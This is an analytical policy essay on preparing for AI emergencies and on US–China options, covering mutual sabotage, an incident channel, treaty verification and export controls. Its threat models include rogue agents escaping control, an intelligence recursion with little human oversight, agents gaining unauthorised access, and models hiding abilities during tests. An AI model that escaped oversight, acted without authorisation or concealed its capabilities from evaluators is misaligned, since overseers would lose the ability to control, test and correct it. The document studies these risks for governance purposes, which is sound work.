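
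China has included AI in its general disaster planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines set out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four stages of response: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials have already used these four stages for natural disasters and public health emergencies, so they would not need to invent a procedure.

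Whether the procedure would work for AI is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues call emergency preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped and say that existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems. The standards committee's safety framework recognises loss of human control as a risk, but it is not binding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. China may have a clearer procedure than the United States for handling a declared emergency, but these documents do not show that its officials could recognise an escaped agent or would disconnect a major company's data centre.

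Zhang and colleagues focus more on preventing emergencies than on responding to them, and compare the two to fire-resistant buildings and fire escapes. They want regulators to require developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. This would supply some of the thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing elsewhere, but it would help only if developers could measure those abilities reliably.

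### Resilience with or without a takeover

Much of this preparation would be worth paying for even if no AI system could ever take over, which is why sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, bases the case on ordinary accidents. He draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents despite their safety devices. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common because they act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already complex. In a 2026 survey he cites, only one in five companies using AI reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

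Jackson also argues that resilience can help a country compete. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to accidents, while another gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The second country nets $10 billion more a year despite adopting AI more slowly. This matters in Washington, where officials often treat safety measures as a disadvantage in competing with China.

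The sceptics' argument does not change the fact that resilience can fail against a sufficiently capable agent, which might destroy a hospital's backups as well as its records. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also protect people from a hostile state or company that controlled one. Open models would then no longer threaten human survival.

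People who think such a system is impossible can reasonably plan only for resilience, but those who think it is possible also need a way to prevent it, which reopens the dispute over slowing AI development. In the RAND study *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, but say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. Vermeer, who found no dependable way to defeat a rogue AI once it had spread around the world, lists shutting down development among the preventive measures others have proposed, but does not assess whether it would work.

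## Deterrence and agreement between the United States and China

A government that slows its own AI developers cannot be sure that developers in other countries will slow down too. The Trump administration uses this argument about China, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way about American companies. Both governments might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each might keep going because it expects the other to.

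*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, a country that can still strike back survives by waiting. Leaving aside the expense of the attack itself, striking first makes sense only if π × V is greater than (1 − π) × D, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, V is the value of winning, and D is the damage the enemy does if its weapons survive. With a 50% chance, winning would have to be worth more than the damage, and with a 10% chance, more than nine times as much. A more destructive war therefore makes attacking less attractive. In the AI race, however, a country suffers the same disaster whether it or its rival loses control of a system. The disaster counts equally against going ahead and against waiting, so its size doesn't affect the choice.

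That conclusion holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless and a second project adds no risk. Suppose each of two projects had an independent 10% chance of ending in disaster. The risk would be 19% with both running and 10% with one, so one country could reduce the risk by waiting even if the other went ahead. If both countries waited, the risk would disappear for as long as they did. Each needs a reason to believe that the other will wait. That reason could be a threat to wreck any project that goes too far, or an agreement that both sides can check.

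### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

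Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could probably dominate all the others, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. A rival would rather risk war than be dominated, so it would threaten to sabotage the project.
3. The leading state would rather limit its AI development than fight.
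4. Both states therefore develop AI more slowly, and neither comes to dominate the other.

The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to an open cyberattack, and then bomb data centres or attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. It also describes a recursion as a plausible way to lose control of AI, because the systems would design their successors with very little human oversight, so even a country's allies would have reason to object. The threat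 could help prevent such a loss of control, but only by influencing the people who decide whether to start a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that their proposal differs from nuclear deterrence because a state would act before its rival succeeded, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want their proposed arrangement to last only some years, until states can set up a more stable one with better verification.

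Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates a prediction and a recommendation that are often conflated. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because rivals would sabotage the attempt. The recommendation is that the United States and China should advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the resulting world too dangerous to aim for. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out a gap in the prediction by asking why states had not already gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects.

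### When the threat is believable

A rival will believe the threat only if carrying it out would be better for the attacker than doing nothing. In the simplest case, that requires:

chance of disaster × cost of disaster > cost of attacking

The cost of attacking includes any retaliation. Suppose a state expects to lose $40 trillion if a rival's AI project leads to domination or a loss of control. Bombing the rival's data centres has a 5% chance of starting a war that would also cost $40 trillion, so the expected cost of attacking is $2 trillion. If the bombing were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed 5%. If the bombing would work only a quarter of the time, the threshold would rise to 20%.

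Covert cyber sabotage might have an expected cost of only $100 billion. With the same one-in-four chance of working, it would be worthwhile above 1%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of missiles. The proposal's weakness is that the more believable threat may do little more than delay the rival.

False alarms could make the same calculation dangerous. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. In 1,000 such situations, the 20 real cases would produce 18 alarms and the 980 innocent ones would produce 98. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, would be genuine. A state with a 5% threshold would attack after every alarm, and more than five in six of those attacks would be mistaken.

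If a second, independent source of the same quality also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm was genuine would rise to 62%. Better information therefore protects the country under suspicion as well as the one that feels threatened. It also strengthens deterrence, which on Myerson's account depends on how much more likely an attack becomes when a country crosses the line. A country that expects to suffer sabotage 90% of the time if it cheats and 70% of the time if it doesn't has little reason to comply.

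### Objections to mutual sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. The table lists six of these features, with replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's objection | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable red line | AI progress is gradual, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | A recursion is a usable red line, and some ambiguity can help |
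| Each side can see an attack coming | A country might hide or disperse its project, and outsiders may misjudge its abilities | Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and transparency measures can improve the view |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a country could still respond to an advanced AI attack | States would disrupt the project beforehand, so they need not retaliate |
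| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Developers can rebuild data centres or move the work | Even imperfect sabotage raises costs and steers a rival towards safer methods |
| Both sides understand the rules | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Attitudes will change as security officials grasp the danger |

The lack of a red line is probably the most serious of these objections. MIRI calls the problem "salami slicing", because a country can advance in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. For example, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, and that share has been rising. If it kept rising toward 100%, a foreign government would have to choose the point at which to risk a war.

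Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. The example is only partly helpful because everyone can see when the power grid has gone down, whereas a laboratory that has automated all its research may look much the same from outside as one that has automated half.

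The time available to respond is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They say that most projections range from months to years, and that other red lines could be set earlier if the one at recursion proves too late.

A threat also depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that Hendrycks and his colleagues underestimate how hard this would be. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Chinese intelligence officers relying on intercepted messages would probably know much less.

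*Superintelligence Strategy* holds that threatening sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. The state could threaten a rival's other assets instead, but that would be blackmail, and any information it extracted would need careful checking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but telling governments that attacks on data centres are legitimate could still make a badly informed government readier to attack.

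It is doubtful that sabotage would stop a project. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's writer had also seen several tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other without halting either side's AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, likewise predicts that sabotage would slow progress but not stop it permanently.

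Wildeford and Delaney worry most about escalation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, in which case the United States could ignore China's threat of sabotage. The United States might also harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky but not obviously worse than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

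Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. They ask why a country should voluntarily halt its own AI project if it would lose the project either way, by stopping or through a rival's sabotage. A country that stops does keep its data centres and avoid a wider conflict. But if sabotage only delays a project, a determined government may still prefer to risk it.

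### The incident channel and the dialogue

The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023, and met again in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

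The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments and officials began to discuss an emergency channel.

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The next exchange is due "by November" in the American statement and "in November" in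 the Chinese one.

Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would bring more warnings of dangerous behaviour before anyone got hurt, but also far more alerts. If each of the roughly 30 incidents that companies disclosed between July and October had required one, Washington would have sent nearly two a week.

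Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the US government can only pass on what companies choose to tell it. Even with such a system, there would have been nothing to report over a hotline in July until OpenAI recognised that the agents were its own.

The channel could be most useful in a crisis like the one RAND simulated, in which officials could not tell whether China or a rogue AI agent had attacked them. Beijing could say that an agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and offer to help stop it, but it could say the same if it had launched the attack deliberately. To be believed, it would probably have to share evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agent's logs or access to the machines running it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect this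 kind of sensitive information.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, including exchanges of good practice in testing advanced models before release and efforts to avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

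After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how it would work in practice.

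China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This wording is broader than Bessent's, which covers only military decisions, and would apply to a laboratory that loses control of its AI agents. A rule about military decisions may also be easy to satisfy without giving humans real control, because an officer who approves whatever the system suggests would still count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

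These results are modest, but much more may not be politically possible at present. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said September's results might already be close to the limit, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

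### Proposals to slow down together

Some of the people building frontier AI have asked for more than a hotline. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Wang, who had helped propose mutual sabotage, warned in an essay on 22 November against a "handover" of society to AI and asked researchers to leave the "default path".

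Embedded evaluators are the easiest of Amodei's steps because a company can admit them on its own. They could also give a government better evidence about its own industry. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company, and a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Only the third step therefore addresses the race between countries, and no company can take it alone.

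MIRI has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. MIRI believes the restrictions would be technically sufficient with today's methods, but it concedes that better methods could weaken them and that the political will does not yet exist.

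The ban on research would be much harder to enforce than the limits on training, because a new training method can begin as an idea in one researcher's head, and testing it on a small scale might not need many chips. But without the ban, researchers could keep finding ways to train more dangerous models within those limits.

A treaty also leaves open whether to use force, because its members need some response to a country that cheats or refuses to join. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, so they see deterrence as a route to agreement. The main difference from deterrence alone is that parties to a treaty would agree in advance on what counts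 as a violation, which would give them a clearer red line than a recursion.

### What inspectors could check

Verification is easiest for the physical equipment, because frontier training needs very large numbers of advanced chips and few companies can make them. Verifying what people are doing with the chips is much harder.

| Object | What outsiders could check | What they could miss | Available methods |
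|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a factory makes and who buys them | Smuggled chips and stocks acquired earlier | Sales and customs records exist; checks on a chip's location are at an early stage |
| Data centres | Construction, power supply and waste heat | Small, dispersed or underground sites | Satellite images, electricity records and visits exist |
| Training runs | An upper limit on the computing used, from the number of chips and the time | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Inspectors could examine logs if the owner let them; tamper-proof records are still a research problem |
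| Models | Results of tests on a copy or through supervised access | Abilities that appear later or that the model hides in tests | Testing exists but depends on access |

The upper limit on computing is crude but useful. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold in Biden's order. An inspector who had confirmed the number of chips could be sure, without seeing any of the company's code, that nobody had completed a run of that size there in a month.

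Location checks could reveal whether someone has moved a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could expose chips smuggled to another continent, but not across a nearby border, and would not reveal what they were computing. Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among possible verification methods, and describe the work on them as early but promising.

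The amount of computing used in training is also a poor measure of a model's ability. MIRI notes that developers can make a model considerably more capable after the main training run by training it further or connecting it to better tools, and that they cannot fully foresee the results. A treaty that covered only the original run would miss these improvements. MIRI therefore recommends setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI, so governments might find it harder to accept.

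Repeated inspections are more likely to find a violation than a single one. If each visit has an independent 30% chance of finding it, two visits have a 51% chance and five have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵).

This works only if the visits are independent. If the violator has hidden the project in a way the inspectors' methods can't detect, they may miss it every time. Visits to declared sites can't find a project at a secret one, so if there were a 20% chance that a country would use a secret site, five visits would find the violation only about 67% of the time. Inspectors who visited monthly would have about a 66% chance of noticing a recursion that took three months, but if it took three weeks, it might start and finish between visits.

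Repeated inspections also produce more false accusations. If each visit to a compliant site had a 2% chance of a false finding, 50 visits would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one. A treaty would need a way to resolve such findings before either side treated them as proof of cheating.

Inspections are also hard to agree on because a visitor who could see exactly how a model was being trained might learn how to copy it, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar reason. An AI inspector could in principle examine everything and report only whether the site complied, but both governments would have to trust it.

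### Export controls and stolen models

Export controls already limit what China can build. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced Chinese customers could buy, and only with a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Before then, companies could get around the controls by renting chips outside China to train their models.

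The controls may allow time for a slower and safer American programme, but in some ways they make both deterrence and agreement harder. A wider American lead gives China more reason to fear domination and to consider sabotage. It also gives Beijing less reason to believe that American proposals for restraint are about safety, which was already a problem in Switzerland. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but China has less reason to accept as it becomes self-sufficient. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and said China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. American companies would have no sales records for those chips, so a treaty would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

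Theft of model weights could undo the effect of the controls. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Stolen weights would let China run a frontier system without paying to train it, although it would still need chips to run and improve the system. Theft might also calm a deterrence crisis, because a country that has copied the leader's model is less likely to face domination. One defender of mutual sabotage made this argument in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, suggesting that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it closes the gap between the two states.

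However, theft of a model increases the risk of losing control of it, because the original developer could no longer shut down every copy. Theft would also weaken a treaty that limits the size of training runs, because a country could truthfully declare that it had never carried out a prohibited run while using a stolen model.

Stronger security could upset mutual sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that sabotage deters only when a project is secure enough to keep its model from terrorists and other private groups, yet open enough for rival states to see its progress and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers became very resistant to covert attack, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A government could try to guard the weights against copying while leaving the data centre open to disruption, but the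 same defences often prevent both, and few security officials would want to justify deliberately leaving a critical facility vulnerable.

### How far the nuclear precedent helps

Arms control shows that enemies can limit dangerous technology without trusting each other. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Negotiators left warheads, which were harder to verify, for later. AI chips and large data centres would be a sensible place to start because they can also be counted.

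The comparison with missiles is weaker for AI models. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied onto a memory device and has civilian uses. People use the same model for medicine and for hacking, so inspectors can't infer much from its existence. Biology may be a closer precedent in this respect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining.

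The Modern War Institute at West Point considers much Cold War thinking about deterrence still valuable if strategists use it carefully. It says one of the most obvious differences between nuclear weapons and AI is how clearly each side can see when the other has crossed a threshold. Private ownership is another difference, because the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they were bargaining over. An American president who signed an AI treaty would be limiting companies with investors and customers, probably through a law that Congress would first have to pass.

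The greatest difference from nuclear arms control may be the time available. The United States and the Soviet Union took 15 years to move from counting launchers by satellite to a 1987 treaty that let their inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect states to have enough time to respond, estimate that an intelligence recursion would last months to years.
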